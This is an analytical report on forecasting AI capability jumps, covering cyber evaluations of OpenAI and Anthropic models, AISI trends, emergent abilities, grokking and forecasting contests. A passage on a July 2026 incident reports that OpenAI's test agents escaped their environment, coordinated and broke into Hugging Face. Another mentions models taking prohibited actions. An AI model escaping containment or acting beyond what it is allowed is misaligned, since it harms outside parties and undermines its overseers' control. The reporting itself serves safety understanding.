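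The level also changed without a large improvement on two of the tests. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the capture-the-flag challenges, and scored 90 per cent against 87 on the web applications. OpenAI had kept the older model below High because it was not consistent enough. OpenAI could therefore no longer rule out the ability in February 2026, but the ability itself may have arrived somewhat later.

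OpenAI also described the target loosely. In its December post, it counted a model as High if the model could "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The system cards before and after that post set a stricter requirement, that the model remove the obstacles to attacks by automating the attacks. A forecaster using the December wording could reasonably have predicted an earlier date.

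### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI does not seem to have published a similar forecast for Critical. In December it wrote only that it expected later models to continue on the same trajectory. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for its coming model, GPT-6 Astra, and that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. On 1 September, after more tests, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

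Just under seven months separated the first model that OpenAI treated as High from the first it designated Critical. The company has not said whether it expected a longer interval, but there is some indirect evidence that it did. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that the early results from Astra were among the developments that had "added urgency" to its work on monitoring, alignment and containment. If OpenAI had expected a Critical model by the summer, it would probably have finished more of that work beforehand. The evidence is weak, because the company was also responding to a break-in by its own agents in July.

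### What Anthropic expected of Mythos Preview

Anthropic noticed during training that Mythos Preview was likely to have very strong general abilities. It was worried that the model might damage the company's own systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic says it discovered a "striking leap" in hacking ability during testing. On this account, the developers expected a strong model but learned how good it was at attacking software only when they tested it.

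Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), security researchers at the company, write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that they "did not explicitly train" the model for these abilities, which came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision. This is plausible, because a programmer who understands a flaw well enough to repair it already knows much of what an attacker needs. But the word "explicitly" leaves open how close some training tasks came to security work, and nobody outside Anthropic can check because the company has not published the list of tasks.

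The link between programming and hacking had also been published before Mythos Preview existed. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on ordinary software engineering tasks, and it reached 76 per cent on the capture-the-flag challenges. Anthropic's researchers could therefore have expected a much better programming model to be better at hacking too, but they had much less evidence for predicting how much better.

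In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its best public model, Claude Opus 4.6, was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The company had asked the model to turn flaws it had already found in the Firefox web browser into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. They also regularly run their models on about a thousand open-source projects and grade the most serious failure each model can cause on a five-point scale. Opus 4.6 reached grade three once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached grade five on ten targets.

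The March report described only Opus 4.6, so it was not a failed forecast. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since late February, and some of them may already have known that the description would soon be out of date. That happened within about a month, but it is little evidence of what the company expected.

The figure of 181 successes also makes the improvement look broader than it was. The system card describes a formal version of the test with 250 attempts, in which the model attacked part of the browser without several of the usual protections. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had already fixed. When the testers removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Over both versions of the test, it used four different flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

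Scores on other tests rose much less. On CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known flaws from a short description, the score rose from 0.67 for Opus 4.6 to 0.83 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench challenges in every attempt, so that test had become too easy to measure how capable the model was.

To compare Mythos Preview's general ability with the earlier trend, Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into a single index. Its models had improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods. The error bars were large, and Anthropic introduced the index with this model, so there is no earlier forecast to compare it with. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gain to specific advances by its human researchers. If so, those researchers probably expected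 some improvement in general ability, though Anthropic has kept the details confidential.

The company admits in the same document that, late in its evaluation, it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate what its models could do. The admission is fairly credible because it reflects badly on the company's own testing.

### The British trend

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested AI models on cybersecurity since 2023. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

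If the horizon doubles every T months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

2^(t/T)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the autonomous cyber capability of AI models was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it tested later, both performed well above both estimated trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which reports these results, leaves open whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

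By a rough calculation, Anthropic's models improved faster than either curve predicted. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, a horizon of 16 minutes. Growing from there to eight hours takes about 4.9 doublings, which is 39 months at the first rate and 23 months at the second. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours, every time. If we read this as a horizon of at least eight hours, Anthropic's models made progress in less than a year that would have taken nearly two years even on the faster curve. The comparison may exaggerate the difference somewhat, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the curve.

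AISI warned that its curve is "not a future prediction". This caution was justified because each fit used only a few models and the estimates for long tasks depend on just six examples. AISI also limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, because without the limit the strongest models succeeded too often for it to estimate a horizon. The February estimate was fairly stable when any single model was left out, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It was also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from software tasks collected by METR, a research non-profit.

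Only the slower estimate, a doubling time of roughly eight months, was public in time to serve as an advance record. The UK government gave that figure when it announced AISI's first report on AI trends, whereas AISI describes the February estimate as internal. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the safety research firm Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The more recent figure falls between the other two estimates. Anyone who relied on any of these figures would have expected rapid progress in 2026, but actual progress was faster.

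AISI's simulated attack is a more realistic test. It has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The improvement therefore looks larger when measured by completed attacks than by average steps.

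In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for GPT-5.5. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better by chance nearly one time in five, because there were so few attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed that network before. AISI concluded that a model's abilities can change noticeably between versions with the same name. Anthropic's April announcement therefore did not settle how capable the model was, even if all its figures were accurate.

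These simulated networks had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI wrote in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The agents left the environment in which OpenAI meant them to work and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had rated its models High for hacking ability since February, but it did not expect the agents to behave this way or the barriers around them to fail.

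OpenAI had assumed that the agents were isolated from one another and from outside systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that agents from its own test had probably been responsible.

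The Preparedness Framework helps explain why OpenAI was not ready for this. For models at the High level, it mainly covers risks that arise once customers can use them. It requires safeguards against risks during development starting at the Critical level. OpenAI says that Astra, the first model to reach Critical, was not involved in the break-in. The agents presumably ran on models at High, so the harm arose inside the company at a level where the framework mainly covers risks from customer use.

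OpenAI had some written warning. In April, Anthropic had reported in the Mythos Preview system card that its models had, in rare cases, taken clearly prohibited actions, and that such actions could be very concerning in a model this good at hacking. Anthropic had carried out a 24-hour review in February because of the same danger.

After the break-in, OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The company also designed Astra's safeguards to stop both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI warned that these safeguards may flag legitimate activity and slow or stop long-running tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

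## How much of a sudden jump comes from the way it is measured?

All-or-nothing scoring accounts for much of the suddenness of the best-known jumps in language models' abilities. It accounts for less of the developers' surprise, because researchers usually found the smoother measures after they had seen the jump. Newer methods can forecast a large model's score from the scores of smaller models fairly well, but researchers have tested them mainly on models that already existed.

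### The claim that some abilities emerge

Jason Wei, first author of the chain-of-thought paper, also led the study that made the idea of emergence famous, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). It calls an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a graph of score against model size, the score stays at the level of random guessing up to some size and then rises well above it. Wei and his colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Twelve of the sixteen authors worked at Google or DeepMind, which had built four of the five model families in the main examples, so the paper also reflects developers' views of their own systems.

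One of the main examples is arithmetic. GPT-3's smaller versions scored close to zero, and so did Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion parameters. Another example is TruthfulQA, for which researchers picked questions that GPT-3 models got wrong. Small versions of DeepMind's Gopher did no better than chance on it, but the 280-billion-parameter version scored more than 20 points above chance.

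The clearest case of developers guessing wrong is Word in Context, the two-sentence test of word meaning. GPT-3 did poorly on it until people found better prompts. OpenAI suggested in the GPT-3 paper that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, but Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design, scored above chance once it reached 540 billion parameters.

Wei's later list of 137 emergent abilities includes 51 subjects from a single multiple-choice test, MMLU, as separate entries. The model size at which an ability appears can also vary. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA and the full GPT-3 had not, possibly because Google had trained it on better data. Two members of the team sorted about 210 tasks by hand and found no clear pattern in which kinds jump.

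### Five symbols

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that a smoothly improving model can appear to jump because of how researchers score it. Suppose an answer has five symbols, such as the digits of a sum, and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the symbols are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with probability p^5, as in Gwern's calculation for reasoning steps.

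| Chance of each symbol being right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong symbols | Average attempts per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 4 | 3,125 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 | 32 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 | 1.3 |

The number of wrong symbols falls steadily, while the share of correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A short test makes the jump look even more sudden. On 100 questions with five-symbol answers, a model with a 0.2 chance of getting each symbol right would score exactly zero about 97 per cent of the time, and would appear to have no ability.

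Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to scaling laws. The loss on a symbol is −ln p, so if the loss falls as a power law when the model grows, p rises smoothly towards 1. They admit that symbols are not really independent, but treating them as independent gives curves much like the published ones.

### Testing the explanation

The Stanford team first had four models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only perfect answers, the scores seemed to jump. When they scored the same outputs by how many symbols had to change to correct each answer, the scores improved gradually. They then wrote more test questions and found that even the small models did better than chance when only perfect answers counted. However, the four models had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. Because the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest,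 the experiment shows that small models were improving but gives little evidence about the shape of the curve between those two sizes.

Next they looked for jumps in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, using a score that divides the total change by the typical step between neighbouring model sizes. For example, results of 1, 2, 1, 2 and 40 per cent score 39, while results of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent score only 4. At most 5 of the 39 main metrics showed possible jumps. In Wei's hand-labelled list, more than 92 per cent of the jumps came from two metrics: exact match, and multiple choice with credit only when the model ranks the right option first. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the metrics cause the jumps, because both are common and would account for many jumps anyway.

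For multiple-choice tasks, the researchers switched to the Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave the right one. Suppose successive models give the right option a probability of 0.45, 0.49 and 0.51. Multiple-choice scoring gives 0, 0 and 1, while the squared error falls gradually from 0.30 to 0.26 to 0.24. LaMDA's jumps disappeared under this measure.

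Finally, the researchers created jumps on purpose in image networks, where nobody had reported any. A family of networks that recognised handwritten digits improved smoothly with size, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for getting a whole set of digits right.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper makes a weaker claim, that some earlier claims appear to be mirages but large models may still have emergent abilities.

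### The replies

Wei and colleagues had already written in 2022 that exact-match scoring could make small improvements look like a jump, and had measured the loss on six tasks where LaMDA's scores jumped. In all six, the loss improved even among the small models that scored no better than chance. But the loss curves did not show at what model size the scores would jump. They also plotted only tasks where scores had jumped, so their results could not show whether the loss looks any different on tasks where scores never jump.

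Wei and colleagues tried scores that give partial credit, including BLEU, and still found jumps on three tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues replied with simulations in which BLEU itself changes sharply when the error rate per symbol changes a little. That is a good answer for tasks where models write text, but it is harder to explain the jumps on multiple-choice tasks. On those, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers rose together as models grew, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two diverged only at about the size where accuracy began to rise sharply. Much of the smooth improvement in loss therefore did not come from telling right answers from wrong ones. LaMDA's Brier scores may have improved partly for the same reason, since that measure also penalizes confident mistakes.

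In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), Sanmi Koyejo, the senior member of the Stanford team, defends giving partial credit for how well a model predicts each digit in turn. The article gives the example of 100 + 278, for which 376 is a much better answer than −9.34. Others have objected that the strict measure is often the one that matters. Wei holds that in arithmetic only the right answer counts. Colin Raffel, another member of the 2022 team, told Communications of the ACM that in such cases models really are "suddenly able to perform a task under the natural definition" of it.

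In his blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares the two measures to ways of tracking an athlete who is learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. Many real tasks are like the hurdle, because one wrong step in a long chain of reasoning can ruin the result. Barak adds that we may not know how to divide a task into simpler parts until we have solved it. This is a serious problem for forecasting, because the parts of a new mathematical proof, for example, are much less obvious than the digits of a sum.

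Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that some jumps remain even with continuous measures or single-step tasks. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a theoretical text from 2026, offers sensible tests for claims of emergence. A claim is stronger if it holds up when researchers change the metric and the prompt, analyze easy and hard questions separately, and examine the model's inner mechanism. Few published jumps have passed all of these tests.

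### Would a smoother measure have prepared the developers?

GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition allow a rough estimate. They rose from under 1 to 8 to 80 per cent as the models grew. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the cube root of each score estimates the chance of getting a single digit right, which rose from under 0.22 to about 0.43 to about 0.93. (This is approximate, since some sums have four digits and a token can hold several digits.) This rise is gentler than the one in the raw scores but still steep. A developer who had made this conversion before training the full model could have expected a score far above 8 per cent, but could hardly have predicted 80 with any confidence.

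AISI's simulated network attack showed the same effect, since Mythos Preview improved much less in average steps completed than in the number of attacks it finished. A developer who tracked steps would have seen models getting closer to finishing. But a company under attack cares mostly about whether the attacker finishes, so the number of finished attacks is the more relevant measure of danger, even though it jumps.

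Other surprises have little to do with scoring. Chain-of-thought prompting more than tripled PaLM's score on GSM8K, though the model and the rule for marking answers stayed the same. A better metric also could not have revealed abilities that OpenAI had not thought to test. Changing the measure removes only part of a jump, as correcting for hardware did with AlphaGo's, and the rest needs another explanation.

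The central objection, which Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made in Quanta Magazine, is that the Stanford paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. Schaeffer and colleagues did recommend using continuous measures and many test questions, but they did not use this advice to forecast the score of a larger model.

### Forecasts from models that score zero

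*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes three later attempts, all from 2024, to predict when abilities will appear. Du and colleagues argued that loss is a better guide than the number of parameters, because an ability often appears when the loss falls below a certain level. Hu and colleagues let a model try each problem until it succeeded, which gave them a number to extrapolate where the usual score would be zero. This can take many attempts. As the last column of the table shows, a model with p = 0.2 needs more than 3,000 per success. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on the task, so that the ability appeared at a smaller size, and fitted a trend to the results.

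The most detailed test comes from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. Two of them, Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, had also signed the 2022 paper that called emergent abilities unpredictable. Their idea is to make a test easier by degrees until even weak models score above zero. They might show the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of the words hidden. They then fit one formula to all the scores:

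accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

C is the logarithm of the model's size or training computation, H is the amount of help, and the other letters are fitted constants. F and L set the floor, and A sets the ceiling. To forecast a large model's ordinary score, the researchers entered its size and set H to zero.

For example, if the floor is 0, the ceiling is 1, β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 6, a small model whose bracket equals −6 without help would score about 0.2 per cent, which a normal test could easily record as zero. With H = 0.5, the bracket rises to −3 and the score to 5 per cent. With H = 0.9, they rise to −0.6 and 35 per cent. These scores are large enough to measure, and can be used with scores from other small models to estimate the constants. A model with a thousand times the computation has a C that is 3 higher, so the formula gives it a score of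 50 per cent without help.

The researchers tested this on Delphi, a family of openly available models trained with increasing amounts of computation. Here they helped the models by mixing in the predictions of a stronger model that could see the solution. Using only models trained with up to 10^20 arithmetic operations, they forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23. The forecast was within 3 points of the real score, 25.9 per cent. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and was still 12 points too low when they included models trained with up to 10^22 operations.

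Across several model families and tests, hinted forecasts reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In the ordinary method's worst case, a curve fitted to two small Qwen models predicted almost 100 per cent for a larger one that scored 12 per cent. The hinted forecast for the same model missed by 3 points.

These results show that small models can contain usable information about a jump that appears only in larger ones. They are not a true advance forecast, because the large models already existed and the researchers could check those models' scores while developing the method. The method also needs several training runs at each size. With one run each, the average error on Delphi was 10.2 points instead of 3.3. It also requires a test with worked solutions, so it works only for abilities that someone has already thought to test.

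### Grokking

A jump can also occur while a single network trains, with no change in its size. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), by four researchers at OpenAI and one at Google, describes small networks that learned simple operations on numbers, such as addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. A network could memorize its training examples and still do no better than chance on new ones. Much later, after it seemed to have nothing left to learn, its accuracy on new examples rose to 100%. The researchers called this grokking.

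Journalists report that the team discovered grokking by accident. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) recounts that Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards wanted to know how many sums a model must be trained on before it can add any two numbers, and that they accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) also describes the extra training as accidental.

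The story is probably true, because the two accounts agree and developers had little reason to continue training a network that had already learned its training examples. But both articles appeared about two years after the paper, whose abstract does not mention an accident. The first article, from March 2024, also places the experiments "two years ago", which would be after the paper came out. Under the grading used for the other cases, the story is a recollection.

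Later researchers examined the networks' internal workings to see what had happened during the long wait. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how small networks do clock addition. The network represents numbers as positions on a circle and adds them by rotating. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is 60 degrees after a full turn, the position of 2.

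Once Nanda and colleagues knew this method, they could measure how much of it was present at each stage of training. The network first memorised its examples, then gradually built the circuit that rotates, and finally removed the memorised answers. Accuracy on new examples jumped only near the end, long after the circuit had begun to form. Barak reports a similar result for another artificial task, in which the important connections strengthened gradually before accuracy rose.

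These inner measures have the same weakness as the smoother scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers usually derive them from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues knew which circuit to look for because they had already seen it work. A developer watching the same network for the first time would have seen only the flat curve.

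Researchers predicted some features of grokking before observing them. The same review describes a theory by Varma and colleagues, in which training favours small parameters and the network eventually relies on the general circuit because it gets the same results with smaller ones. The theory predicted that a network could also lose its general method and return to memorising, which experiments confirmed. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking in networks that handle images, language and molecules, and removed it from the arithmetic tasks where it was first seen. The long delay therefore depends on how developers set up the training, and a team that understands the cause can sometimes prevent it.

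## How accurate were forecasts written down before the result?

Written forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in both directions. Outside forecasters mostly underestimated how well AI systems would score on tests of mathematics and hacking. Developers who set themselves broader goals, such as building a chess champion or a program that can operate any computer, sometimes expected to reach them years or decades too early.

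Written forecasts matter because the surprises that people retell are a selected sample. Developers have good reason to describe an ability that arrived early, but less reason to describe one that arrived on schedule, which is dull, or one that never arrived, which is embarrassing. Someone who had heard only about AlphaGo, GPT-3 and Mythos Preview would conclude that AI always advances faster than expected. A forecasting contest largely avoids this problem because the organisers choose the questions and collect the answers before anyone knows which results will be striking.

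Successful forecasters are also a selected sample, because we seldom hear about the people whose forecasts were poor. One who did well is the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 published what he expected to happen in AI up to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the writer jokes that he "got it all right" and then lists exceptions. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years before his date, and the rise in AI-generated propaganda that he expected did not come.

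### The MATH contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist, organised a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that Steinhardt's group had recently released. The best score on it was then 6.9 per cent. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the forecasters' central estimate for MATH was 12.7 per cent for 2022 and slightly over 50 per cent for 2025. The result in 2022 was 50.3 per cent.

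Google published the model behind that score, Minerva, on the date the forecasts were for. If it had published a day later, the best score on that date would have been about 7 per cent, and the same forecast would have been too high. A single date is therefore a poor test of a forecast when scores improve in large jumps. The forecast for 2025 is better evidence that the participants underestimated progress, because Minerva came within a point or two of it three years early.

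Forecasts for the other benchmarks were closer to the results. Forecasters expected 57.1 per cent on the multiple-choice test MMLU, and the result was about 68. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on recognising actions in videos, and somewhat slower on recognising images that had been deliberately tampered with.

Hypermind's website limited how wide a range participants could give, which may have made them look more certain than they were. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast in software without this limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3 per cent by 2026. Eli Lifland, who took part in the contest, called his own MATH prediction "quite poor".

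A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested that the forecasters could have done better by giving a wider range, since only GPT-2 and GPT-3 had been tested on MATH by then, and neither with chain-of-thought prompting. Scores on new benchmarks can also rise very fast at first. The best score on LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, rose from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year of its release.

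The following year Steinhardt published his own forecasts. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH result of 69.6 per cent fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had thought a higher score slightly more likely than a lower one. The MMLU result fell at his 66th percentile. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well, but the Hypermind forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

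Some forecasters may have overcorrected after Minerva. On Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the community's median forecast was 76.3 per cent, and the result fell just below the middle half of its forecast. The community did much better on *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), which asked about the best score by 2025, with a median of 95 per cent against a result of 94.8. But that question stayed open until the day it resolved, so the median probably reflects scores that people already knew.

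One Hypermind participant wrote that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. People with a duty of secrecy should abstain in this way, so these contests mostly measured what outsiders expected and provide little evidence about what people who had seen the models expected.

### The 2022 tournament and the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest in 2022, mainly about threats to humanity. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) and 89 experts took part, and they stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022. By the time of the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks or the Mathematical Olympiad. The table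 shows the probability, in per cent, that each group had given to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2 | 25 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

An event with a 9 per cent chance happens about one time in eleven, so no single row proves much, but the four together are harder to attribute to bad luck. The chance of all four happening cannot exceed the chance of the least likely one, which is 2.3 per cent for the superforecasters and 8.6 per cent for the experts. If the four were independent, the chance would be about 3 in 100,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. The right figures probably lie in between, because one mistaken belief about the pace of language models would have affected all four forecasts.

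The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Their low forecasts for AI therefore did not come from general pessimism about new technology. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute explains that such a rule suits slow-moving quantities and unlikely events, which many of the questions were about.

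The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

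The benchmark's organisers keep changing its problems, so a later model could score lower on a harder set. The forecast for 2026 was still too low, because the institute will count the best score, which is now at least 33 per cent. A reader also pointed out that the subset had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems AI systems had already solved. Luck could have helped, though a model with a 14 per cent chance on each problem would solve five or more only about one time in twenty.

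The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares panel members' answers from the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, and finds that both experts and superforecasters came to expect a greater impact from AI.

### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people about several benchmarks, most of whom came through social media and the site's newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were unusually optimistic about the pace of AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

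| Measure | Starting point | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking challenges | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

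Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The largest miss was on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. Some participants expected the companies to avoid reporting high scores on it because such scores would attract scrutiny. Their mistake was partly about how companies behave, and a contest on published results cannot separate that from misjudging what the models can do.

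Forecasters were reasonably accurate about OpenAI's risk levels. They gave a 60 per cent chance that its models would rise from Low to Medium in cybersecurity under the company's 2023 framework, and the models did. They gave only a 30 per cent chance of a rise to High for chemical and biological risks, which also happened. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

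Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, came third in this survey but underestimated AI progress the next year. In mid-January 2026 she forecast the time horizon that AI would reach on software tasks by the end of the year, at a 50 per cent success rate. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that her forecast already looked clearly too low by early March. Other forecasts were too high. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, one social media user expected a score of 75 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025, when the best score was 37.2 per cent.

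### Abilities that came late

Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of the first AI programs, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat the champion 40 years later. This is a fair test of a developer's forecast because Simon named the achievement and a deadline.

OpenAI's Universe project of December 2016 is a less clear case. It let an AI agent practise on games, websites and other programs by reading the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI hoped to train one agent that could quickly master unfamiliar programs. It gave no date, but presumably thought the goal was close enough to work on. Eight years later, the best system completed less than a quarter of OSWorld's simple computer tasks. The year after that, the best system completed almost three quarters, more than the forecasters in the AI Digest survey had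 expected.

Press reports in late 2024 said that OpenAI's next large model, released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, had performed worse than staff had hoped. The reports relied on unnamed people's accounts of those hopes, so they don't show how far the model fell short of any written forecast.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in July 2026 that agents had advanced more slowly than he had expected. He was recalling that expectation after the fact, although an executive who is spending heavily on AI has little reason to invent it. A related guess of his was recorded in 2025, that AI would write most of the code for Meta's own coding-agent projects within 12 to 18 months. The later remark does not show that this guess was wrong, because AI could write most of that code while agents still disappointed him at other work.

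These four examples are as hand-picked as the famous surprises, and only Simon's prediction can be scored. Still, they show that developers do not always underestimate what AI will be able to do.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and becomes far more capable than people. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that adding detail makes any scenario less likely to come true as a whole. Lifland's own dates were later, so the scenario did not represent every author's best guess.

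AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. At that pace, an event the scenario placed in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would arrive in May 2029, after 32 / 0.65 ≈ 49 months.

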